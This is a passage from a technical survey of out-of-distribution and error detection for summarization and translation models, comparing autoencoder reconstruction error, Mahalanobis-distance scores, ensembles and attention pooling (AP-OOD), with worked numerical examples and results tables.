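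Two later papers help explain why. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, argue that an autoencoder cannot learn to copy every input if its bottleneck is smaller than half the size of the layer before it. For states of 512 numbers, this guarantee covers a bottleneck of 128 units but not one of 256, which is exactly half. Networks with larger bottlenecks will not necessarily learn to copy, however. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) found that autoencoders without any bottleneck could still detect anomalies reasonably well on many kinds of data, and concluded that copying is harder to learn than people had assumed.

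Even if a larger network does not copy everything, it can reproduce unfamiliar states too well. Suppose the training states form two groups, one along the horizontal axis, such as (1, 0) and (2, 0), and one along the vertical axis, such as (0, 1) and (0, 2). A linear autoencoder with two units reproduces both groups perfectly, but it also reproduces (2, 2), which belongs to neither. With one unit, it can preserve only one line, so it loses detail in at least one of the familiar groups. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, describe these as opposite failures of reconstruction-based detection, where a network with too much capacity misses anomalies and one with too little gives false alarms.

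Experiments in other fields show both effects. Yamaç and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and used it to detect the other digits. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 9 units raised AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893. In *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics*, a 2025 particle-physics paper, a standard autoencoder reconstructed its training data better as the bottleneck grew from 4 to 8 to 12 units, but it generally became worse at detecting anomalies, and its results varied more between training runs.

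The best size therefore has to be found by experiment, and a low reconstruction error on held-out text similar to the training data is not enough to choose it. Niehues and Pham compared their three sizes on the same annotated sentences that they used for the final results, which may slightly favour the best-performing size. The gap between 256 and 512 units on the decoder side was only 5 sentences at 10% review and 3 at 20%, so their result supports starting with half the state size and trying others, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

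### Unfamiliar inputs that reconstruct well

The main objection to the method is that nothing in training makes the autoencoder reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly. The loss includes only training examples, so the error on other inputs can be high or low. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, calls it "outlier reconstruction" when the error on unfamiliar inputs is low. CMS is a particle detector at CERN, and the collaboration wanted to use autoencoders to find unknown kinds of particle jets among ordinary ones.

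Bouman and Heskes prove that every linear autoencoder has this problem. An autoencoder with d bottleneck units perfectly reproduces any point on a certain d-dimensional flat surface, no matter how far it is from the training data. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, can behave the same way. Beyond the edge of the training data no more units switch on or off, so the network becomes linear there. Sigmoid networks, like the one Niehues and Pham used, did better in these experiments because their units level off. But when the training data formed two clusters, a sigmoid network also had low errors in the empty space between them.

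Bouman and Heskes then looked for failures in an image autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They picked a point in the bottleneck far from those of the training images and decoded it into an image. The result resembled none of the three digits, but its reconstruction error was only 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. Whether regions with this problem appeared depended on the digits and the random initialization, and some vanished and reappeared from one training epoch to the next. An autoencoder can therefore pass one test and still fail on later inputs.

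These images were constructed to fool the network, so they don't show how often the problem affects real inputs. Blurred photographs are a more ordinary case. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a type that also forces its bottleneck values to follow a simple distribution, on sharp images. It reconstructed strongly blurred images more accurately than sharp ones, since blurring removes fine detail, which is the hardest part to reproduce. Its average AUROC for detecting blur was 0.133, far below chance.

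A similar effect could occur in translation if an unfamiliar input is simple, such as a list that repeats one common word. This is a guess based on the image results, and the German–English experiment can't confirm it or rule it out. All the sentences in that experiment came from TED talks, so it measured how well reconstruction error can be used to detect bad translations of familiar material, not whether the autoencoder can be used to detect unfamiliar material such as a wiring manual or a legal contract.

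Developers can check for the problem before relying on the score by running the autoencoder on texts unlike the training data, such as texts from another domain, texts in another language or sentences with shuffled words. They can then compare the reconstruction errors with nearest-neighbour distances to a stored sample of training states. A text with a large distance but a small error is a case of outlier reconstruction. Bouman and Heskes also recommend searching for such cases directly. They could search a grid with two bottleneck units, but they suggest gradient-based optimization for larger bottlenecks. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) warn against reading a reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is wrong.

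### Training the autoencoder to reject

One group of remedies changes the training so that low errors outside the training data carry a penalty. The CMS Collaboration builds on the normalized autoencoder, which treats a low reconstruction error as a high probability. During training, a sampling procedure looks for inputs that the network currently reconstructs well, and the loss compares their errors with those of real training examples:

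$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{training data}}[E(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{model}}[E(x')]$$

Minimizing the loss lowers the reconstruction error E on the training data and raises it on the samples. In the diagonal example, the sampler could move outwards from (3, 3) without the error increasing, and training would then raise the error there. The collaboration found this loss unstable, so its own version directly minimizes the Wasserstein distance between samples and training data, which measures how far one distribution must be moved to match the other. On simulated particle jets, the new version performed well for a wide range of signals that an ordinary autoencoder failed to detect. The sampling adds computation to training but not to scoring a new input.

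Yamaç and colleagues instead create their own unfamiliar examples by disturbing normal ones. If s is a training example, s̃ its disturbed version and ŝ the reconstruction of s̃, they add the loss

$$d(\hat{s}, s) + \max\big(0,\; \alpha\, d(\tilde{s}, s) - d(\hat{s}, \tilde{s})\big)$$

where d is a distance and α sets the margin. The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the original, and the second pushes it away from the disturbed version. Across 16 tests with damaged images, this raised the average AUROC from 0.504 to 0.929. The training disturbances included blur and noise, which makes some of these tests easier, but detection of rain also improved from 0.440 to 0.946 although no training image contained any. On the handwritten digits, the same change raised AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.897. To apply the method to translation, one could add noise to the hidden states or corrupt the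 source sentences, but the guarantee that Yamaç and colleagues prove covers only the kinds of disturbance used in training.

### Adding other measures

SAGE, which Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025) present in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, keeps the reconstruction error but does not rely on it alone. It uses a supervised autoencoder, which has a third part that predicts a label from the bottleneck values. Training minimizes the reconstruction error and the prediction error together, so the bottleneck has to preserve what matters for the task. For each new input, SAGE takes three measures:

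- the average distance to the nearest training examples in the bottleneck space;
- the reconstruction error;
- the uncertainty of the predicted label.

It converts each measure into the share of training examples with a more extreme value, and takes the geometric mean of the three shares. For example, if 50% of the training examples have a larger distance, 40% a larger reconstruction error and only 1% a more uncertain label, the score is

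$$\sqrt[3]{0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.01} \approx 0.13$$

A single very unusual measure is therefore enough to give a low score. In this study too, blurred photographs had lower reconstruction errors than the training images, but SAGE could filter them out because their distances were larger and their labels less certain. Images of pure noise received perfectly confident label predictions, but could be detected with the other two measures.

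On handwritten digits, the average score was 0.441 for normal test images and 0.075 for distorted ones. Schreyer and colleagues then used the score to filter a separate classifier's input. Removing images that scored below 0.05 raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the distorted images from 0.76 to 0.90. SAGE still missed some errors, such as a flipped 5 that looks like a 2.

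SAGE needs the bottleneck values of all training examples, so it brings back some of the storage that the autoencoder was supposed to remove. The values are small, though. At 16 numbers per token, the bottleneck size in SAGE's colour-image experiment, the TED talks would need about 0.23 GB. Schreyer and colleagues also warn that the stored values, together with the decoder, could reveal private training data. They tested SAGE on images and on a table of shellfish measurements, where each input has one label or one number to predict. A translation has no single label, so SAGE would have to use the output probability instead.

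### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers now also use sparse autoencoders, which have a middle layer much larger than the input but activate only a few of its units at a time. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, train them on the token states of language models. An unfamiliar input may then show up in two ways, as a large reconstruction error or as an unusual set of active units. Their score adds the two:

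$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here x is the state, x̂ its reconstruction, s the median reconstruction error on the training set, z<sub>i</sub> the activation of unit i, and p<sub>i</sub> the share of training examples that activate this unit. A unit that is active in half of the training examples adds nothing to the score, while one that is active in 1% of them adds about 4.6 times its activation. So an unfamiliar state can get a high score even if the network reconstructs it well, as long as the reconstruction uses rarely active units.

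To test the idea, Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model on simple stories without typos and then added typos to new stories. When every word contained a typo, the model's states activated nearly 30% more distinct units than for clean text. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, typos in 5% of the words lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark from 66.7% to 51.0% and increased the number of active units. These are averages over many questions, so they don't show that the score can identify which questions the model gets wrong.

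*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on several layers of an image classifier. It scores a new image by comparing its active autoencoder units with the average pattern for the predicted class, without using the reconstruction error. An image can therefore be reconstructed well and still count as unfamiliar. Translation has no classes, so one would first have to decide which training patterns to compare with.

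## Replacing the stored examples with a fitted Gaussian

One can also summarize the training states without a neural network by fitting a Gaussian (the bell-shaped normal distribution) to them. Ren and colleagues score a new input by its Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the training mean scaled by how much the training data vary in each direction. Researchers had already used this distance with classifiers. For example, *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) used it to find requests that a chatbot had not learned to handle, with a separate mean for each kind of request. Ren and colleagues have no such classes, so they use a single mean for all the training data.

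### Fitting and scoring

1. Run the trained model over a sample of its training data. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 articles for summarization and 100,000 sentence pairs for translation.
2. Average the top-layer encoder states of each input, which gives one vector per example. To score outputs instead, feed the decoder the human-written output and average the decoder states.
3. Compute the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each component varies and how the components vary together.
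4. Average the states of a new example in the same way and compute its distance from the mean.

If z is the averaged vector of the new example, the score is

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, but it ranks examples in the same order.

Suppose the training vectors are (1, 1), (5, 5), (2, 4) and (4, 2). Their mean is (3, 3), and averaging the products of their deviations from it gives

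$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.625 & -0.375 \\ -0.375 & 0.625 \end{pmatrix}$$

A new vector (6, 6) deviates from the mean by (3, 3), and a new vector (5, 1) by (2, −2). Their scores are

$$\mathrm{MD}(6,6) = 0.625\cdot 9 + 0.625\cdot 9 - 2\cdot 0.375\cdot 9 = 4.5$$

$$\mathrm{MD}(5,1) = 0.625\cdot 4 + 0.625\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 0.375\cdot 4 = 8$$

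The point (6, 6) is farther from the mean in Euclidean distance, at 4.2 compared with 2.8 for the other point. But the training vectors have a variance of 4 along the diagonal and 1 across it, so a deviation of the same size is more unusual across the diagonal.

The example also shows a weakness of the Gaussian, which gives the mean, (3, 3), a score of 0 even though no training vector lies there. If the training data consisted of two separate groups, such as sports reports and legal notices, the Gaussian would give its best scores to vectors in the empty space between them. A nearest-neighbour search would avoid this because it measures distance to the training vectors themselves.

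For states of 512 numbers, the mean and covariance contain 512 + 512 × 512 = 262,656 numbers, almost as many as the 262,912 parameters of the autoencoder with 256 units. Because the covariance matrix is symmetric, storing half of it is enough. Fitting the Gaussian is also simpler than training the autoencoder, since it only requires running totals over the training vectors. It has no random starting point, so repeating the fit on the same vectors gives the same score.

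### How the Gaussian relates to the autoencoder

Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, called principal components, along which the data are uncorrelated. If u<sub>j</sub> is the unit vector of direction j and λ<sub>j</sub> the variance along it, the score is a sum over all the directions:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = \sum_{j} \frac{\big(u_j^T(z-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

A linear autoencoder with k bottleneck units amounts to principal component analysis. After training, it preserves the k directions with the largest variance and discards the rest. Its squared reconstruction error is the sum of the squared deviations in the discarded directions, without the division by λ<sub>j</sub>.

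Robust density estimation scores the preserved directions instead. Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) adopt it from text classification in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*. The method reduces the vectors to their leading principal components and computes the Mahalanobis distance there. It estimates the covariance from the most compact subset of the training examples, so that a few outliers cannot inflate it. The table shows all three scores for the example above, with one preserved direction and without the robust covariance estimate.

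| New vector | Mahalanobis (both directions) | Linear autoencoder (discarded direction) | Robust density estimation (preserved direction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| (5, 1) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| (100, 100) | 4,704.5 | 0 | 4,704.5 |

The last two columns add up to the Mahalanobis score only because the variance in the discarded direction is 1. If it were 0.01, the Mahalanobis score of (5, 1) would be 800, while the autoencoder's error would still be 8.

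Niehues and Pham used a sigmoid in their autoencoder, so the comparison holds only roughly for their model. They acknowledge that their error weights every dimension equally, although some dimensions may matter more for predicting words. The Gaussian only partly solves this, because it weights directions by how little the training data vary along them, which may not match how much the decoder relies on them.

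In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) combine the two scores by adding the Mahalanobis distance between bottleneck values to the reconstruction error. This catches inputs like (100, 100). They report that the combined score often improved detection on images.

No study seems to have directly compared the autoencoder and the Gaussian on text generation. The existing results don't allow an indirect comparison either, because Niehues and Pham scored single tokens to find faulty translations of TED talks, while Ren and colleagues scored averages over tokens to find texts from other sources. A fair test would fit both methods to the same states, score at the same level, and use the same test sentences.

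### Subtracting a background

Some texts are unusual by any standard, such as a BBC article consisting mostly of football scores. It may be far from the average BBC article, but it is even farther from the average web page. Ren and colleagues therefore fit a second Gaussian to a broad background corpus and subtract the distance to it:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}_{\text{train}}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_{\text{background}}(z)$$

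They call this the relative Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the football article has a distance of 900 from the BBC data and 950 from the background, while a CNN article has distances of 850 and 700 (invented numbers). The plain distance ranks the football article as less familiar than the CNN article. The relative distance is −50 for the football article and +150 for the CNN article, so it correctly ranks the football article as more familiar. Each distance is twice the negative logarithm of a Gaussian's density, up to a constant, so the difference compares how well the two Gaussians fit the text.

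For summarization, the background was C4, a large collection of English web pages. The translation model works on single sentences, so its background was ParaCrawl, a collection of English–French sentence pairs from the web.

The output version also needs background outputs, but web pages don't come with summaries. Ren and colleagues therefore have the model summarize the pages and fit the background Gaussian to those summaries, while they fit the training Gaussian to human-written ones. This also helps because the model's summaries of web pages may contain the flaws it produces on unfamiliar material. If the model summarized some web pages as "All images are copyrighted", for example, a CNN article given the same summary would be closer to the background and get a higher score.

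The background has to be broader than the training data. In the two-dimensional example, a background with the same mean and a variance of 16 in every direction gives the vector (100, 100) a relative distance of 4,704.5 − 1,176.1 = 3,528.4, which correctly marks it as unfamiliar. A background variance of 1, which is less than the variance of the training data along the diagonal, gives 4,704.5 − 18,818 = −14,113.5, so the most distant vector looks like the most typical one. A background collection of very uniform texts could cause this problem in some directions.

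Ren and colleagues tested a different background by replacing ParaCrawl with single sentences from C4. No AUROC for the encoder states changed by more than 0.05, except on legal texts. They conclude that the method is not particularly sensitive to the choice of background. But both collections are broad samples of the web, so the test doesn't show what happens with a narrow background.

With a background corpus available, one can also train a classifier. Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell training vectors from background vectors, and used its log odds for "background" as the score. If both classes are Gaussian and equally large, the log odds are

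$$\log\frac{p(\text{background}\mid z)}{p(\text{train}\mid z)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{RMD}(z) + \text{constant}$$

When the two covariance matrices are equal, the quadratic terms cancel, leaving a linear function like the one logistic regression learns. This function has only 513 parameters for vectors of length 512. The relative distance allows the covariances to differ, so its boundary between the two classes can be curved.

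### Detecting articles and sentences from other sources

Ren and colleagues used the scores to distinguish BBC articles from text in five other datasets. The near shifts are two news datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom, which collects articles from 38 publishers. The far shifts are Reddit stories, forum discussions and chat dialogues. The table gives the AUROC for each dataset.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | Forum discussions | Chat dialogues |
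|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Encoder, nearest neighbours | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.955 |
| Encoder, plain distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Encoder, relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Encoder, logistic regression | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Decoder, plain distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
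| Decoder, relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Decoder, logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

All the methods detect chat dialogues fairly well, but the CNN and Daily Mail articles are harder to detect. Perplexity does worse than chance on them. Subtracting the background raises the encoder score from 0.651 to 0.828. Podolskiy and colleagues found similar confusions between closely related requests in their chatbot data, where a model that had learned to recognize requests to send a text message also accepted "read my friend's text message".

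Replacing the stored examples with a Gaussian does not always improve the score. Ren and colleagues write that nearest-neighbour search is not as good as the Gaussian, but on the CNN and Daily Mail inputs the search had an AUROC of 0.887, higher than both Gaussian distances. The relative distance was better on the other four sources. Ren and colleagues took the search settings from earlier work instead of tuning them.

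Logistic regression separates the sources best, but it gives near and far shifts largely the same scores. The relative distance places the other news articles between the BBC articles and the dialogues, which is more useful if the system should still summarize other news. A classifier may also rely on a single identifying feature, such as formatting that all the BBC articles share, though Ren and colleagues did not test for this.

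The high decoder score for the CNN and Daily Mail articles needs confirmation. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the plain-distance test with PEGASUS and the BBC data. They obtained 0.690 for the encoder, close to the earlier 0.651, but only 0.627 for the decoder, compared with 0.944 earlier. On the other three sources they tested, their decoder scores were within 0.06 of Ren and colleagues'. The cause of the large gap is unclear, so it is safer to test decoder states on one's own model before using them to detect near shifts.

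For translation, Ren and colleagues trained an English–French model on WMT15 benchmark data and compared held-out sentences from that data with other texts.

| Score | News from 2014 | Medical | IT | Koran | Subtitles | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.570 | 0.363 | 0.343 | 0.657 | 0.359 | 0.633 |
| Encoder, plain distance | 0.534 | 0.704 | 0.828 | 0.737 | 0.900 | 0.668 |
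| Encoder, relative distance | 0.798 | 0.840 | 0.959 | 0.957 | 0.969 | 0.943 |
| Encoder, logistic regression | 0.864 | 0.813 | 0.928 | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.963 |
| Decoder, plain distance | 0.609 | 0.784 | 0.900 | 0.838 | 0.935 | 0.794 |
| Decoder, relative distance | 0.786 | 0.845 | 0.951 | 0.939 | 0.959 | 0.922 |

The relative distance again beats the plain one, except on legal texts, where its AUROC is below 0.5. Perplexity is misleading for medical texts, IT texts and subtitles, because the model assigns higher probability to its translations of them than to its translations of familiar sentences.

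Ren and colleagues observe that decoder states work better for summarization and encoder states for translation. They suggest that bad summaries, which may repeat themselves or have nothing to do with the article, look very different from human-written ones. However, the encoder's advantage in translation depends on the background. With the plain distance, the decoder did better on all six kinds of text in the table.

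*Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise* (2022) reuses the relative distance to find noise within an article. It fits each Gaussian to 10,000 examples and scores parts of the input separately.

### Comparison with ensembles

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared the plain Mahalanobis distance and robust density estimation with scores based on a single model's output probabilities and with ensembles of five models. An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task from different random starting points. When the models disagree about an output, that output is probably unreliable.

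The translation experiments used mBART, a multilingual model with 611 million parameters, fine-tuned once for English–German and once for English–Russian. The unfamiliar inputs were sentences with shuffled words, French sentences, audiobook transcripts and Reddit comments. The table gives the AUROC of the best method of each type, with the Gaussian methods applied to encoder states.

| Translation model and unfamiliar input | Output probability | Ensemble | Mahalanobis | Robust density estimation |
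|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, shuffled words | 0.58 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| German, French sentences | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| German, audiobook transcripts | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| German, Reddit comments | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Russian, shuffled words | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Russian, French sentences | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Russian, audiobook transcripts | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
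| Russian, Reddit comments | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The ensemble column overstates how well an ensemble would do in practice, because it shows the best ensemble score for each row. Which score is best changes from row to row, and an operator would have to choose one in advance. For example, the score that reached 0.86 on French sentences with the German model reached only 0.45 with the Russian model.

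The French sentences show why output probability can fail. The German model often copied them unchanged and assigned the copies very high probability. For "Son côté humain est ressorti", the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.05 based on output probability and 0.97 based on Mahalanobis distance.

With the Russian model, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than output probability on everything except shuffled words. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the density methods as slightly worse on French sentences and Reddit comments, but the gap on French sentences is 0.14. They don't explain why the results differ between the Russian and German models. One possible reason is that the Russian training set, with 62 million sentence pairs, is about ten times as large as the German one, so its states may be more spread out and harder to describe with one Gaussian.

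Detecting the audiobook transcripts may also be easier than it sounds, since the paper's examples are entirely in capital letters. Similar AUROCs can also accompany very different drops in translation quality. The Mahalanobis distance detected Reddit comments about equally well for both models, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.72, but BLEU on those comments fell from 30.9 to 11.0 for German and only from 31.0 to 24.4 for Russian.

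For summarization, Vazhentsev and colleagues fine-tuned BART, with 139 million parameters, on BBC articles, emails, movie reviews or debate arguments. They then tested how well different scores could distinguish each model's training kind of text from the other three kinds and from shuffled words. The Mahalanobis distance on encoder states had an AUROC of at least 0.95 in 15 of the 16 settings. The exception was the model trained on BBC articles and tested on movie reviews, where it had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for one ensemble score and 0.95 for the distance on decoder states. For the model trained on movie reviews, output probability did far worse than chance at detecting the other three kinds of text, while the Mahalanobis distance separated them perfectly from movie reviews.

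Robust density estimation on encoder states did worse than output probability when the BBC articles were the training data, with an AUROC of 0.80 for emails, 0.66 for debate arguments and 0.58 for movie reviews. Vazhentsev and colleagues don't explain why. The method discards the directions in which the training data vary least, so it would miss texts that differ mainly in those directions, like (5, 1) in the example above. It also estimates the covariance from the most compact part of the data, which may leave out legitimate kinds of articles in a varied news collection.

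The question-answering experiments used T5, with 77 million parameters, without training it further on the question sets. The distance therefore measures similarity to a chosen set of questions rather than to the model's own training data. When the familiar questions were in English and the unfamiliar ones in Russian, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.00, while one ensemble score had 0.02. T5 answered the Russian questions with meaningless strings of letters. But familiar questions didn't guarantee correct answers, since even a larger version of T5 answered only 17% of the questions in one English set correctly.

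The Gaussian's main advantage over ensembles is speed. In the translation test, generating the outputs took 150.3 seconds. The Mahalanobis distance on encoder states added 2.0 seconds (1.3%) and robust density estimation added 14.6 seconds, while the ensemble took 9,533 seconds in total. The paper reports an overhead of 18–20% for the density methods, which doesn't match its timings. That figure appears to be their total time as a share of the 834 seconds the output-probability run took.

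Vazhentsev and colleagues tested other ways of turning token states into one vector. Averaging the token states from the last layer was the most reliable. When they instead averaged the encoder states across all layers and then took the maximum of each component over the tokens, the AUROC for audiobook transcripts with the Russian model fell from 0.86 to 0.13.

### Too few examples for the covariance

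A covariance matrix computed from n vectors can describe variation in at most n − 1 directions, so with 512 dimensions it needs at least 513 examples to have an inverse. For example, the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) all lie on the diagonal. They have no variance perpendicular to it, so the formula would divide by zero in that direction. The usual workaround, the pseudoinverse, ignores that direction, so the vector (1, 3) gets a score of 0, as if it were perfectly typical.

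Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much the number of examples used to estimate the covariance matters for a chatbot. They fine-tuned a language model, whose vectors have 768 numbers, on five examples of each of 12 kinds of request. With the same fine-tuned model, the AUROC was 0.850 when they computed the covariance matrix from these 60 examples and 0.989 when they computed it from about 30,000, so the poor covariance estimate caused most of the shortfall. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, even though a covariance matrix of this size has no inverse when it is computed from fewer than 769 examples.

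Someone with only 60 examples can use shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here d is the number of dimensions, tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances, I is the identity matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Talur and colleagues set α to 0.1. In the example with three vectors, this gives a variance of 1.27 along the diagonal and 0.067 perpendicular to it. The vector (1, 3) now gets a score of 30, while (4, 4), which continues along the diagonal, gets 6.3. The Ledoit–Wolf estimator chooses α automatically from the data and performed almost the same in their tests.

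With five examples per kind of request, shrinkage improved the AUROC on all four versions of their data. The gain was largest with only three kinds of requests (15 examples), where the AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.949. With 1,500 examples, the shrunk and ordinary estimates both reached 0.961. These results are for classification. The problem is unlikely to arise for an ordinary summarization or translation model with 10,000 or more examples, as Ren and colleagues used. It could matter for a model adapted to a narrow domain, such as one manufacturer's manuals, if only a few hundred training documents exist.

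## Scoring tokens rather than sentence averages

Ren and colleagues average an input's hidden states and score the average once, while Niehues and Pham's autoencoder scores each token and then combines the scores into one. The order matters because an average can resemble the training data even when none of the individual hidden states do.

### Averaging first or scoring first

Suppose each hidden state is a single number, and the states of ordinary tokens have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary ten-token sentence has the states 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1, ±1.5 and 1. In a second sentence, an unfamiliar technical term with a state of 6 replaces the last token. A third sentence comes from a slightly different domain, and its states are each 1 higher than those of the ordinary sentence. The table gives distances from the mean.

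| Rule | Ordinary sentence | One unfamiliar term | All states higher by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the states, then measure the distance | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Measure each token's distance, then average | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Measure each token's distance, then take the largest | 1.5 | 6 | 2.5 |

If the tokens are independent and normally distributed, about 6% of ordinary sentences have an average at least 0.6 from the mean, but only about one in 2,000 has an average at least 1.1 away. About 12% of ordinary sentences contain a token at a distance of 2.5 or more, and practically none contain one at 6. Averaging the tokens first is therefore better at detecting a small shift in every token, while the largest token distance is better at detecting a single strange word, and the mean of the token distances is a compromise between the two.

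Niehues and Pham call the last rule the minimum because it keeps the lowest confidence. They also apply it within words, so a word that the tokenizer splits gets the lowest confidence among its pieces.

In a real model, the encoder reads all the tokens together, so a strange term also changes the hidden states of its neighbours, and averaging may hide it less than in this example. Niehues and Pham conclude from their nearest-neighbour searches that measuring each token seems important. But at 20% review, the token search found only four more faulty sentences than the search with averages, and at 10% it found one fewer. These differences are too small to show that measuring each token matters.

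### How length affects the minimum

Long texts get higher scores under this rule, as they do with the autoencoder's largest error. In the example, a limit of 2.8 flags 5% of ordinary ten-token sentences but 92% of ordinary 500-token articles. Keeping the rate at 5% for the articles requires raising the limit to 3.9, which is still below the strange term's score of 6. Averaging first makes the strange term harder to detect in longer texts, because the term moves the average by 1.9 standard deviations in a ten-token sentence but only 0.27 in a 500-token article.

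The same effect appears in *CLASP* (2026), a defence against text that corrupts a language model's hidden states. CLASP classifies tokens and flags a document if any token's score exceeds a threshold. The best thresholds were between 0.04 and 0.34 for classifying single tokens, but above 0.98 in most settings for flagging whole documents. The minimum therefore needs separate limits for short and long texts.

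### Different sentences with the same average

Hofmann and colleagues illustrate the weakness of averages with two-token sequences. Each in-domain sequence has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each out-of-distribution sequence has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average near (0, 0), so no score computed on the average can separate them.

Scoring each token separately would solve this example, because (−1, 1) is far from every in-domain token. AP-OOD (attention pooling for out-of-distribution detection) still pools the tokens but learns which ones to emphasize.

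### From the Mahalanobis distance to AP-OOD

The derivation starts from the Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions, but absorbs the division by the variance into the vectors w<sub>j</sub>:

$$d^2_{\text{Maha}}(\bar z, \mu) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \big(w_j^T \bar z - w_j^T \mu\big)^2, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_j w_j^T$$

Here z̄ is the average state of the new text, and D is the number of components in a hidden state. The vector w<sub>j</sub> can be, for example, the unit vector of a principal component divided by the standard deviation along that component.

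The next step replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which tokens that match a query vector count more. Each w<sub>j</sub> now serves as both the direction and the query. For a text with token states z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>S</sub>, the pooled state is

$$\bar z_j = \sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s z_s, \qquad p_s = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w_j^T z_s)}{\sum_{r=1}^{S} \exp(\beta\, w_j^T z_r)}$$

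The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the weights favour the best-matching tokens. AP-OOD pools all the tokens of the training corpus in the same way to get a reference μ<sub>j</sub> for each query, and the squared distance becomes

$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big(w_j^T \bar z_j - w_j^T \mu_j\big)^2$$

where M is the number of queries, or heads.

In the two-token example with query (1, 1) and β = 1, the in-domain tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with the query, so their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the pooled value is 1.93. Both out-of-distribution tokens have a dot product of 0, so their pooled value is 0. The squared distance to the in-domain reference is 3.72 for the out-of-distribution sequence and 0 for the in-domain one. The out-of-distribution distance falls to 0.85 with β = 0.25 and to 0 with β = 0. Hofmann and colleagues' version of this experiment matches tokens to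 the query by Euclidean distance, which works better in two dimensions.

AP-OOD learns the queries by making the distances of the training texts small. Queries of zero would achieve this perfectly and detect nothing, so the loss subtracts a term that grows with their length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d^2(Z_i) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \lVert w_j \rVert^2$$

Z<sub>i</sub> is the token states of training text i, and N is the number of texts. When β = 0, the logarithm gives a query the same scaling as the Mahalanobis distance. A query of length a, in a direction where the training averages have variance v, contributes a²v − log a² to the loss, which is smallest at a² = 1/v.

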